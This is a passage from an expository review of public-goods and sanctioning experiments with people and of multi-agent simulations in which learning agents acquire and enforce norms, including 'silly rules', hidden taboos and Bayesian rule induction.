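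Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch (2011), in *Asymmetric obligations*, found a similar pattern among 156 students in Bonn, who played ten rounds in fixed pairs with 100 units each per round. Where both partners had a stated minimum of 80, the pair contributed 150 units in the first round, compared with 106 where both had a minimum of 20. Over all ten rounds the averages were 117 and 103. In later rounds, people with the high minimum were more likely than those with the low one to contribute less than 20. They suggest that breaking the rule feels equally bad however far short a person falls, so someone who has decided to break a demanding rule may as well keep nearly everything.

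In some pairs, they also gave the partners different minimums, 80 for one and 20 for the other. People followed their own minimum just as closely as when both partners had the same one. If the statement worked mainly by changing what people expected of their partners, someone with a minimum of 80 should have given less when their partner's minimum was only 20. This suggests that a sense of personal duty mattered more than expectations, at least in pairs.

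It is less clear whether a stated obligation needs a penalty to change behaviour. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch cite earlier work by Galbiati and Vertova as showing that obligations without incentives are too weak to matter. They also mention an experiment in which a minimum imposed from outside had no significant effect, and others in which a minimum that participants had voted for had an effect. But Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, report a sizeable effect even without incentives, and strong, sustained cooperation once they added incentives too weak to make contributing profitable. The only finding common to these studies is that a stated obligation with a weak penalty can change behaviour for a time.

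### Choosing to live with sanctions

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* in which participants could sanction one another but nobody stated how much they ought to contribute. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every participant chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Researchers have since given language models the same choice. Participants received 20 tokens and could contribute to their own community's project, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could spend on rewarding or penalising others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a penalty took away three.

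A participant earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, a 2023 replication, give the original results for the first and last rounds:

| | Sanctions, round 1 | No sanctions, round 1 | Sanctions, round 30 | No sanctions, round 30 |
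|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average payoff | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

In the first round, members of the community with sanctions contributed almost twice as much as the others but earned less. They earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Without penalties, contributions of 13 tokens would have given them about 47.8 tokens each, so penalties reduced earnings by roughly 8.6 tokens per member. By the last round, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.2 tokens, because almost everyone was contributing and there was hardly anyone left to punish.

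Before round 5, members of the community with sanctions averaged 36.7 tokens per round, while members of the community without sanctions averaged 42.6. After round 5, the averages were 47.1 with sanctions and 41.4 without. At these averages, a member of the community with sanctions would have been about 23 tokens behind after four rounds and would have needed about four of the later rounds to catch up. In a game of only five rounds, the community without sanctions would have looked like the better choice.

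Only about 22 per cent of high contributors in the community with sanctions punished low contributors, so most high contributors benefited from enforcement without paying for it. The final gap in payoffs between the communities does not measure exactly what sanctions are worth, because people chose which community to join. The few who remained in the community without sanctions may have been those least inclined to contribute anywhere.

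Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance: most participants ended up with sanctions, and those participants contributed and earned more. Unlike in the original experiment, a majority in every laboratory (53 to 69 per cent) chose sanctions in the first round. As in the original, participants with sanctions earned less in that round, averaging between 33 and 36 tokens in every laboratory, compared with about 44 for those without.

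Oxford and Warsaw were the exceptions. In Oxford only 64 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and payoffs were not significantly higher with sanctions in either city. This was mainly because people were still punishing heavily after 30 rounds, which used up much or most of what they had gained by cooperating. In Warsaw, contributions averaged 18 tokens in the last round, which should have given members a payoff of about 50.8, but they received 45.8. In Oxford, penalties cost members about 6 tokens each.

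### Punishing the people who contribute

Sanctions can fail more completely if members punish those who contribute. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. They define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens participants spent about as much on it as on punishing people who had contributed less than the punisher.

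In the worked round, free riding gains a player 12 tokens. Five deduction points take away 15, which is enough to deter it. But if contributors also receive two points each, they lose 6 tokens, so punishment takes only 9 more tokens from the free rider than from a contributor. Free riding is then profitable again, although the group punishes it as severely as before. Deterrence depends on the difference between the penalties for free riding and for contributing, so each point assigned to a contributor cancels a point assigned to a free rider and costs the group another 4 tokens.

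The results fit this arithmetic. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston, and cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Without punishment, averages ranged only from 4.9 to 11.5. The option to punish raised contributions in eleven cities, where the increase was at least weakly significant, and had no significant effect in the other five.

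In three cities, average contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without: 5.7 compared with 6.4 in Athens, 6.9 compared with 7.6 in Riyadh, and 9.9 compared with 10.0 in Muscat. Payoffs there must have fallen further, since the players also bore the cost of the penalties. In Boston, average contributions were 18.0 with punishment and 9.3 without. The increase was worth 5.2 tokens per person per round, but the players would have lost this gain if each had assigned an average of 1.3 penalty points per round.

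Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the option to punish benefits a group only if its members have strong norms of cooperation. In countries where survey respondents more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, students punished free riders more and contributors less. Students also punished contributors less in countries with a stronger rule of law.

However, the experiment did not measure whether the four members of a group agreed on what each should contribute, and revenge may explain much of the antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a high contributor. In seven cities, players who received more punishment in one round clearly assigned more antisocial punishment in the next. Free riders can retaliate even when they know what the others expect. An experimenter has to introduce or remove a shared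 standard to find out how much it matters.

### Asking the group what everyone should give

Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, studied both stated obligations and the choice of penalties. In their main treatment, 128 participants in Zurich, divided into eleven groups of nine to twelve, played five ordinary rounds and then 20 rounds in which they could choose among four communities. The first had no punishment. In the second, members could punish one another, as in the earlier experiments. Members of the third could also do this, but before anyone contributed, the experimenters privately asked each member how much everyone should give and showed all the members the average answer. The experimenters asked the same question in the fourth, but its members elected one of themselves each round to do all the punishing and shared the cost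 equally.

The average answer was not binding. Fehr and Williams cite another experiment in which the same kind of request had no effect without punishment but a large effect with it. In their own experiment, almost nobody chose punishment without the request. In the first round, 37 per cent chose no punishment and 36 per cent chose peer punishment with the request, while most of the rest chose the elected judge. After a few rounds, over 80 per cent were in the two communities with both a request and punishment, where contributions began at about 90 per cent of the maximum and soon approached 100 per cent.

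The early loss also largely disappeared. Fehr and Williams measure efficiency on a scale where 0 means no cooperation and no punishment, and 100 per cent means full cooperation with no punishment. An older ten-round experiment with peer punishment and no stated standard had averaged −5.1 per cent, so its participants would have been better off neither cooperating nor punishing. The communities with an elected judge reached about 80 per cent in the first round. Peer punishment with the request did better than no punishment in that round, though the difference was only marginally significant. From the fourth round on, it did clearly better.

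Fehr and Williams ran the experiment again without the request to test its effect. Far fewer people chose peer punishment, and during the first twelve rounds those who did contributed and gained significantly less than in the version with the request. Groups with an elected judge did almost as well as before, except in the first three rounds. This makes sense if the request helps punishers agree, because a single judge has nobody to disagree with and the group has less need of a stated number.

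Electing the punisher may also matter. Fehr and Williams describe another experiment in which the organisers appointed one participant as the permanent punisher, and many of those appointed punished people who had contributed more than average. Participants liked this arrangement even less than peer punishment. In the Zurich experiment, participants elected cooperative people, who did not punish high contributors.

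Removing the request also changed who joined each community, so the comparison does not isolate the request's effect on behaviour. When the request was available, the more cooperative participants moved first into the communities that had it, asked for high contributions and then made them. To test the role of this sorting, Fehr and Williams assigned another 128 people to communities in the same pattern, without giving them a choice. Groups with an elected judge still reached high cooperation with relatively little punishment, but took considerably longer.

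### What participants already know

Before anyone had been punished, people in Zurich said that everyone should contribute a lot, and they did so themselves. They already knew that contributing was the approved behaviour. Asking them what everyone "should" contribute assumed that they had views on the matter, and their average answer mainly settled the amount. The students in Siena also gave 8.3 tokens out of 20 when no rule required them to give anything.

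The results from the 16 cities suggest that such views come from outside the laboratory. In cities where players later spent more on antisocial punishment, contributions were already lower in the first round with punishment available, before anyone had been punished. In *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, Fehr and Schurtenberger argue that norms explain much of how people behave in these games, but warn that researchers can explain almost any behaviour as obedience to a norm unless they identify the relevant norm independently.

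When people already agree that contributing is good, a stated number can therefore help them agree on how much to contribute and whom to punish. A player in the berry patch who does not know whether the group approves of red, green or blue has much more to learn, and none of these experiments put people in that position.

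## Simulated foragers with a hidden rule, and the use of silly rules

A newcomer to a group has to learn what the rules are and whether anyone enforces them. A posted rule helps with the first but doesn't prove that anyone enforces it. Laboratory participants arrive with expectations about both, whereas simulated agents know only what the researcher gives them. In a 2018 simulation, agents know every rule but not how many members punish violations. In a 2022 simulation, they know neither the rules nor how to punish. In both studies, a group can benefit from enforcing rules that are pointless in themselves.

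### Dark feathers and long arrows

A silly rule is an enforced rule whose content does not directly affect anyone's material welfare. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell (2016) argued at a conference, in *Pervasive Spurious Normativity*, that societies have good reason to keep many such rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) modeled this idea in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*.

Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a fire, and keep their arrows warm until they store them. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. They shot most of the game with a shotgun.

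*Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in an Awá village who had lost his group in a raid and wandered for years. He makes his arrows 2.3 metres long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and decorates them with bright feathers. His neighbours mock the arrows, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. "Silly" is an outsider's word here, since the Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

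Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, which explains how such rules can last. But their result gives no reason to expect a group to be better off with them. Following and enforcing them takes effort that could go into something useful.

### A group that members can leave

In the 2018 model, members of a group meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. Each meeting falls under one of the group's rules, and an outsider, whom the paper calls a scofflaw, decides whether to break it. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Showing that they are punishers lowers their payoff by a small amount, *c*, in every interaction. The scofflaw breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher.

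Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members can leave the group for a payoff of zero. Ignoring the cost of signalling, staying is better only if more than half of the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share of punishers.

Each member estimates the share of punishers from two running counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers, and expects the next bystander to be a punisher with probability α/(α + β). The starting counts represent earlier experience. A member who starts with counts of 30 and 20 estimates the share at 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or about 0.59. A member who starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also begins at 0.6, but the same meeting lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4. Members may stay for a while even when the estimate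 is below a half, because staying brings more information. Once they leave, they learn nothing further, so they never have a reason to return.

The only benefit of silly rules in the model is that an interaction under one updates the counts just as much as an interaction under an important rule, while the victim has nothing at stake. Nobody punishes anyone, because the scofflaw reacts to the signal that others are ready to punish. Members therefore observe only this signal, which lowers the sender's payoff.

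The density, *d*, is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. These interactions come on top of the important ones. At a density of 0.9, members have ten interactions in the time that members of a group without silly rules have one. To keep the important interactions worth the same at every density, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the discount factor γ to

γ*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

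When γ and the density are both 0.9, the discount factor for each interaction is 0.99, so ten interactions discount the future about as much as one did before.

The extra observations make mistakes much less likely. Suppose 60 per cent of members are punishers. After five interactions in a group without silly rules, a member has observed five others, and the chance that most of them were non-punishers is 32 per cent. In the same time, a member of a group with a density of 0.9 has observed fifty, and the chance is about 6 per cent.

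If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. To prove this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a member who watches for 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions, where *d* is the density of silly rules, and then makes a final decision. Raising the density from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the number of interactions watched from 10 to 100, but reduces the average number of important ones among them from 0.1 to 0.01. As the density approaches 1, the member learns the true share of punishers at almost no risk.

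### How many silly rules a group can afford

Signalling usually has a cost, and only punishers bear it. A high cost can therefore drive out the members the group most needs. With 60 per cent punishers, the victim of an important interaction gains 0.2 on average. A member is the victim half the time, so membership is worth 0.1 per important interaction. A punisher's signalling costs per important interaction are *c*/(1 − *d*), so punishers lose by staying if *c* is greater than 0.1 × (1 − *d*). At a cost of 0.02, this happens when silly rules govern more than 80 per cent of interactions, and at a cost of 0.0005, only when they govern more than 99.5 per cent.

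Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of cost and density, in three situations:

| | True share of punishers | Starting counts | Effect of a high density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident, with reason | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling costs rise |
| Members are unsure, without reason | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signals are cheap, more groups survive and keep more members |
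| Punishers have become a minority | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signals are cheap, groups collapse sooner |

Silly rules were purely a burden in the confident groups, because members already had the information the signals provided. At a cost of 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size.

When members were unsure, about 75 per cent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived a period long enough for 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules either died out or lost most of their members before stabilising. Hadfield and colleagues compare this situation to the arrival of new members whose willingness to enforce the rules is unknown.

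Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster collapse in the third situation as a success. When only 40 per cent of members are punishers, the average victim loses 0.2 in each important interaction, so members are better off leaving. At a signalling cost of 0.0005, most groups with many silly rules had collapsed after a few important interactions per member, while the others took much longer.

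The simulations measure the number and size of surviving groups, which are only rough guides to welfare. They do not add up what members earned or what punishers spent on signals. Even at a density of 0.9, half the members of a typical surviving group had left, although they would have been better off staying.

The result also depends on punishers enforcing every rule. If villagers mock a man for his feathers but do nothing when someone steals, the mockery is poor evidence that they would help a victim of theft. The 2024 experiment that found people punishing defection but not failures to conform to the majority suggests that people who are willing to enforce one sort of rule may not be willing to enforce the other.

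Where it does carry over, silly rules can give people a reason to expect others to join in enforcement, which a posted rule cannot. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the first buyer to boycott needs to believe that the other will join. A written rule specifies what both buyers should boycott, and frequent enforcement of trivial rules could give them grounds for that belief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a related worry about artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, that join human groups and ignore their silly rules. These agents might leave people with less evidence about whether their neighbours enforce any rules, much as if the group had fewer silly rules. The researchers leave the question open.

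### A berry that poisons slowly

The 2018 agents knew the rules and could signal perfectly from the start. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that had to learn everything by trial and error, including how to walk up to a berry and aim at another agent. The agents in their game do not plant anything, unlike those in Allelopathic Harvest, and berries grow back fast enough that agents do not compete for them.

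Each population had twelve agents, and eight of them, chosen at random, played in each episode of 1,000 time steps. Each agent saw a small square of the map around itself as coloured pixels. Eating a berry earned 4 points. There were 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour, and the pink ones were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and from then on other berries were worth 1 point instead of 4. Nothing in the game showed that an agent was poisoned.

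Some populations lived under a rule, or taboo, against eating pink berries. The game displayed the rule nowhere. When an agent broke it, the agent changed colour in the eyes of the others but could not see the change itself. Köster and colleagues call such an agent marked. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another, and the payoffs depended on whether the target was marked:

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group total |
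|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The punisher loses 20 points every time it fires. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives the 35 points that the target loses, and the mark disappears. A rule that no agent can see therefore determines which punishments earn a reward. An agent can learn to punish correctly by firing only at marked agents, without working out which berry they ate.

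Compliance is harder to learn, because an agent must connect being punished with what it had just eaten. Once it does, it has a strong reason to comply. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating one loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent.

Punishment can easily lose the group more points than it saves. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each later berry, so a correct punishment offsets the points it loses only if it prevents agents from eating at least seven berries while poisoned. An incorrect punishment loses the group as many points as eating about eighteen berries while poisoned.

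### One rule, two rules or none

Köster and colleagues compared populations with no rule, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with a taboo on both that berry and a harmless one. They trained fifteen populations in each taboo condition and measured welfare as the sum of everyone's points, minus the points lost through punishment.

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. Under either set of rules, agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents without a rule. After the initial learning period, populations with rules also earned more in total, even though punishment reduced their earnings.

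For a while, populations with the additional pointless taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the populations with one taboo and two:

| Period of training | Test statistic, *t*(28) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

The advantage in the fourth and fifth periods is large, at about 1.4 and 1.2 times the standard deviation among populations, and it remains significant after a correction for testing ten periods. The benefit was not significant in any other period. The extra rule helped populations reach high earnings sooner, but there is no good evidence that it raised their final earnings. Training lasted about a billion steps, and the advantage appeared between 300 and 600 million.

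At first, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries, as expected when twice as many are forbidden. They also received more punishment. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one taboo, and spent less time poisoned.

### Practice in punishing

The delay explains why agents without a rule kept eating pink berries. In the 100 steps before the poison takes effect, an agent eats many other berries and may meet several other agents, any of which could seem to have caused its falling income. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem, and the training method probably made it worse. Agents learned from stretches of 100 steps at a time, so the berry and the first drop in income never fell within the same stretch. A punishment usually comes much sooner, which makes it easier to learn the connection between eating the berry and being punished.

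Agents have to become good at punishing before any of them can learn from being punished. In all conditions, they first learned to stop firing at unmarked agents. Under the taboos, punishment of marked agents then rose sharply as agents got better at finding and hitting them. It fell again only when agents began to avoid forbidden berries.

A silly rule speeds up this sequence because it gives agents more violators to practise punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so agents that practise on those who eat the harmless berry also get better at punishing those who eat the poisonous one. Learning to comply does not transfer in the same way, since each taboo concerns a different berry. But agents learn each taboo faster when other agents punish violations quickly and reliably.

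To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues put copies of them alone in a room with a single object and timed how long they took to approach it, up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn during these tests. Agents trained with two taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished a marked agent sooner than agents trained with one.

The comparison between conditions is a proper experiment, so the silly rule did cause the temporary gain. The evidence that it helped by giving agents practice at punishing is weaker. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less of the second fifth poisoned (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance. The tests in the empty room gave similar correlations, −0.86 and −0.46. Köster and colleagues point out that populations with two taboos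 all punished a lot and spent little time poisoned, which leaves less variation to correlate. A more direct test would be to give agents the skill of punishing from the start and see whether the silly rule still helped.

Following the silly rule also required little sacrifice, because an agent that gave up the harmless berry still had 22 other safe kinds to eat in a world with plenty of food. In the 2018 model, too, silly rules helped only when agents gave up little to follow them.

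The game leaves out the conflict of interest that makes many norms necessary. An agent that breaks the taboo by eating the poisonous berry harms only itself, and the rule protects agents from making this mistake out of ignorance. In the planting game, by contrast, an agent that knows everything about berries may still prefer to let others do the work.

### Who pays the punishers

The most serious objection is that the designers rewarded agents for punishing. In Henrich and Boyd's theory, and in most of the experiments with people, punishing leaves the punisher worse off. In this simulation, an agent that hits a violator gets nearly as much reward as it would from four berries. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve without it. They claim only that more rules give agents more chances to practise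 punishing, so they learn faster that it is rewarded.

The punisher's 35-point reward comes from the violator, and every correct punishment still lowers the group's total by 20 points. These payments therefore cannot explain the higher earnings under two taboos.

The designers give the simulation a judge that never makes a mistake, uses no resources and transfers the fine at once. Agents depend on its accuracy. With a gain of 15 for a correct punishment and a loss of 20 for an incorrect one, an agent benefits from punishing, on average, only if it is right more than four times in seven. A human group would have to hear witnesses and settle disputes to reach that standard, and somebody would have to provide the time and resources.

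Köster and colleagues defend the scheme with a historical parallel. In medieval Iceland, the Law Speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful, and citizen juries could declare violators outlaws. There were no public enforcers, but citizens could take an outlaw's property without being punished. This shows that a society can reward punishers with what violators lose. Iceland's classifications were public, however, while the simulated agents benefited from a similar institution that they could not consult. Even the populations with a hidden rule therefore had substantial institutional support.

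They also suggest how the reward for punishing could arise without a designer. One possibility is Henrich and Boyd's mechanism, in which people punish those who fail to punish and tend slightly to copy the majority. Köster and colleagues expect that if the game marked agents for failing to punish a violator, others would learn to punish them too. The environment would still have to supply the marks and the rewards, in this case for punishing non-punishers. Another possibility is that victims originally rewarded people who helped them retaliate. This could work for theft, but a taboo on poisonous food has no victim other than the violator.

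In the populations without a rule, where punishment never benefited the punisher, agents stopped firing at one another faster than in either of the other conditions.

### After the first studies

Both simulations are early work with simple agents. The foraging study first appeared in January 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Its agents were small neural networks that began by behaving randomly. Köster and colleagues warn that a population of twelve is too small to represent a human society. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about food, poison and human customs, so results about how slowly these agents learned may not apply to it.

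Later studies adapted this design. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues replaced the environment's fixed rule with one that each agent learns from the punishments it observes, and made the reward for punishing part of the agent's own motivation. *Altared Environments* kept the hidden-rule payments but changed the amounts, and added a place where agents could see the rule. *Reading the Room* (2026) and *NormGym* (2026) use silly rules to test language models, because a model cannot have learned an invented rule from its training data.

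Reputation might replace the rewards supplied by the designer. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied learning agents that could punish and choose their partners. If agents prefer partners who punish defectors fairly, a punisher can regain the reward it loses by punishing through better partnerships. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, but punishment by an agent's own partner left populations with significantly higher total rewards.

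More capable agents do not necessarily punish others at their own expense, or use punishment well when it is available. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that costly sanctions in a public goods game did not increase cooperation among language-model agents at any model size tested. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed what rules their group should have, in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer. They never proposed a rule under which members would punish one another at their own expense.

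## Two systems in which agents work out norms with no stated rule

In the foraging simulation, the designers chose the taboo, and the game marked whoever broke it. In two other systems, the environment contains no rule, and any norm exists only in how the agents behave and what they expect of one another. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn from a public record of who punished whom. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents watch what others do and work out which rules would explain it. Neither system has a chief, a court or a posted list of rules, so the results indicate how much a group can achieve with an implicit institution alone.

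### Learning from everybody's punishments

Vinitsky and colleagues released their study in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. Their agents can punish one another by firing a short-range beam. When one agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all opportunities to punish in the group, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. The researchers compare this record to gossip, or to a database in which self-driving cars from rival companies log every honk of a horn. The companies could share this database without revealing what their cars are trying to achieve.

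Each agent has two neural networks. One chooses its actions. The other is a classifier, which takes the image that a potential punisher saw and estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in view. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play, and every opportunity to punish enters the record.
2. Each agent adjusts its own classifier to predict the record better.
3. An agent that hits another receives an internal reward if its classifier put the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more, and an internal penalty if the estimate was lower. Holding fire brings neither.
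4. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more, counting the food it eats, the punishment it suffers and its internal rewards.
5. The new behaviour produces a new record.

In the berry-planting game, the internal reward is 0.2 and the internal penalty is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2. As in the foraging simulation, the designers reward agents for punishing.

Agents also have good reason to avoid being hit. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

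### How a small bias grows

Vinitsky and colleagues observed a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in the agents' early, mostly random punishment grew into strong ones. This can happen because of how the classifier was trained. Approvals are far more common than punishments, so the researchers gave the two groups equal total weight. An accurate classifier will therefore give an estimate above 0.5 for any behaviour that makes up a larger share of the punishments than of the approvals, even if agents rarely punish it.

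Suppose agents have the same number of chances to punish red planters and green planters, and by luck they punish red planters 3 per cent of the time and green planters 2 per cent of the time. Red planters then account for 60 per cent of the punishments and just under 50 per cent of the approvals. The classifier's estimate is about 0.55 for red and 0.44 for green. From then on, an agent gains 0.2 for punishing a red planter and loses 0.4 for punishing a green one, although the original punishment rates differed by only one percentage point.

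Agents now fire more at red planters and less at green ones, which widens the gap in the next record. Planters learn that red gets them hit more often, so they switch to green. The whole group ends up punishing red planting and planting green.

The same process can discourage free riding. Agents in this version may turn grey after eating, so a grey agent has probably not planted recently. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents may start with simple habits, such as firing at anyone who might compete for a nearby berry. If those competitors are often grey, the habit could develop into a norm against free riding.

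An agent's colour can also be misleading. Once most of the map is one colour, there is little left to replant, so even agents willing to plant would turn grey. In early versions, agents learned to recolour berries quickly just to avoid looking like free riders. The designers then made an agent less likely to turn grey as the map became more uniform.

### One colour, but perhaps the wrong one

The researchers compared these agents with otherwise similar agents whose classifiers had no influence on them. They ran the planting game 20 times with 16 agents, of which eight preferred red berries, eight green and none blue. When the classifiers had influence, the most common colour came to cover more than half the map on average, and the group earned more in total. This total includes the points agents lost when punished but excludes the internal rewards, which represent a motive to punish and not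 a benefit to anyone.

The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has a similar structure. Agents eat apples, which grow faster when the agents clean one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other. If they clean both equally, they are no better off than if they clean neither. In ten runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one kind than agents without it did, and they again earned more in total.

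They achieved this by changing whom they punished rather than by punishing less. They hit others about as often as agents without the classifier did in the planting game, and more often in the cleaning game. In the planting game, the pattern of punishment made planting the dominant colour safer than free riding or planting the second most common colour.

Different groups settled on different colours, and many chose blue, which no agent preferred. A berry is worth 1.5 on average on an all-red map but only 1 on an all-blue one, so the group earns a third less from the same number of berries. Blue is still better than an even mix. A group that happens to plant a lot of blue early and to punish those who plant nothing can therefore end up with a norm that helps everyone but is worse for the group than either alternative. One group later went back to free riding altogether.

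Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how their agents select a norm. They think there may be games in which the same agents would always choose a harmful or very unfair one, and they note that enforcement may not always be worth the effort. The classifier also needs a visible sign of what an agent has done. Agents in these games display the colour of their recent work, but a seller who has cheated a buyer shows no such sign.

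The comparison also doesn't show why the system works, because agents in the control groups lacked both a usable prediction of what the group would punish and a reward for acting on it. Testing a group with the prediction but not the reward would show how much the prediction helps on its own.

### Inferring a rule from what others pass up

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do not punish. They live in a world with apple orchards, a river and patches of land owned by particular agents. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some rules apply only to one of these roles.

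The system represents a norm as a yes-or-no test of an agent's behaviour. A prohibition always forbids a particular effect, such as stepping onto a cell that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation starts when a condition holds and gives the agent a fixed time to respond. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. The researchers generated 68 possible norms, including many pointless ones, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

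A learner starts by giving each possible norm a probability of 0.05. It assumes that everybody follows one shared set of norms and already knows what they are, while pursuing their own interests. It then asks how likely each observed action would be if a given norm were in force. If *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to an agent that follows norm ν, the likelihood is

P(*a* | ν) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*)),

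so agents usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the norm:

P(ν | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | ν) × P(ν).

The learner applies this rule to each norm separately, as if no other norm existed, because considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too much computation.

If an agent is standing next to an apple on a neighbour's land, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, ignoring what happens later and the small penalty for moving. Without a norm, the agent takes the apple with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. If there is a norm against taking it, a violation subtracts 1, which cancels the gain, so the agent takes it with probability 0.5.

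The agent leaves the apple. The learner's new probability that the norm exists is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) = 0.09.

Each further refusal multiplies the odds by 1.86, and after ten refusals the probability is 0.96. In the main experiment, the learner starts to obey a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. If an agent takes the apple, the odds fall by about a third, so the learner can tolerate some violations.

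The ten refusals can come from ten different agents because the learner assumes that they all follow the same norms. If it thought each agent might have its own rules, it would have to collect evidence about each one separately, and could not use that evidence to work out what it should do itself. The learner also needs to see agents in situations where they would be tempted to break the norm. An agent is equally likely to walk across an empty field with or without the norm, so the learner gains nothing from watching it do so.

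### One learner among three who know the rules

In the main experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. The researchers ran it 13 times for 300 steps each. The learner acquired most of these norms within that time, whereas reinforcement-learning agents such as those in the berry games need millions of steps.

The learner is this fast in large part because it starts with the ability to plan ahead, a reasonably accurate model of the world and the other agents, and a list of 68 possible norms that includes all five correct ones. The reinforcement-learning agents start with none of these.

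The learner also picked up many rules that nobody was following:

| Share of the 300 steps completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual norms that the learner had accepted | 25% | 57% | 79% | 83% |
| Accepted norms that were actual norms | 47% | 43% | 34% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had accepted roughly four of the five actual norms and about nine others. Some of the extra norms were near-duplicates, because a rule about a river that is 40 per cent dirty overlaps with one about a river that is 30 per cent dirty. Others came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw them move when it was more than 55 per cent dirty and concluded that such movement was forbidden.

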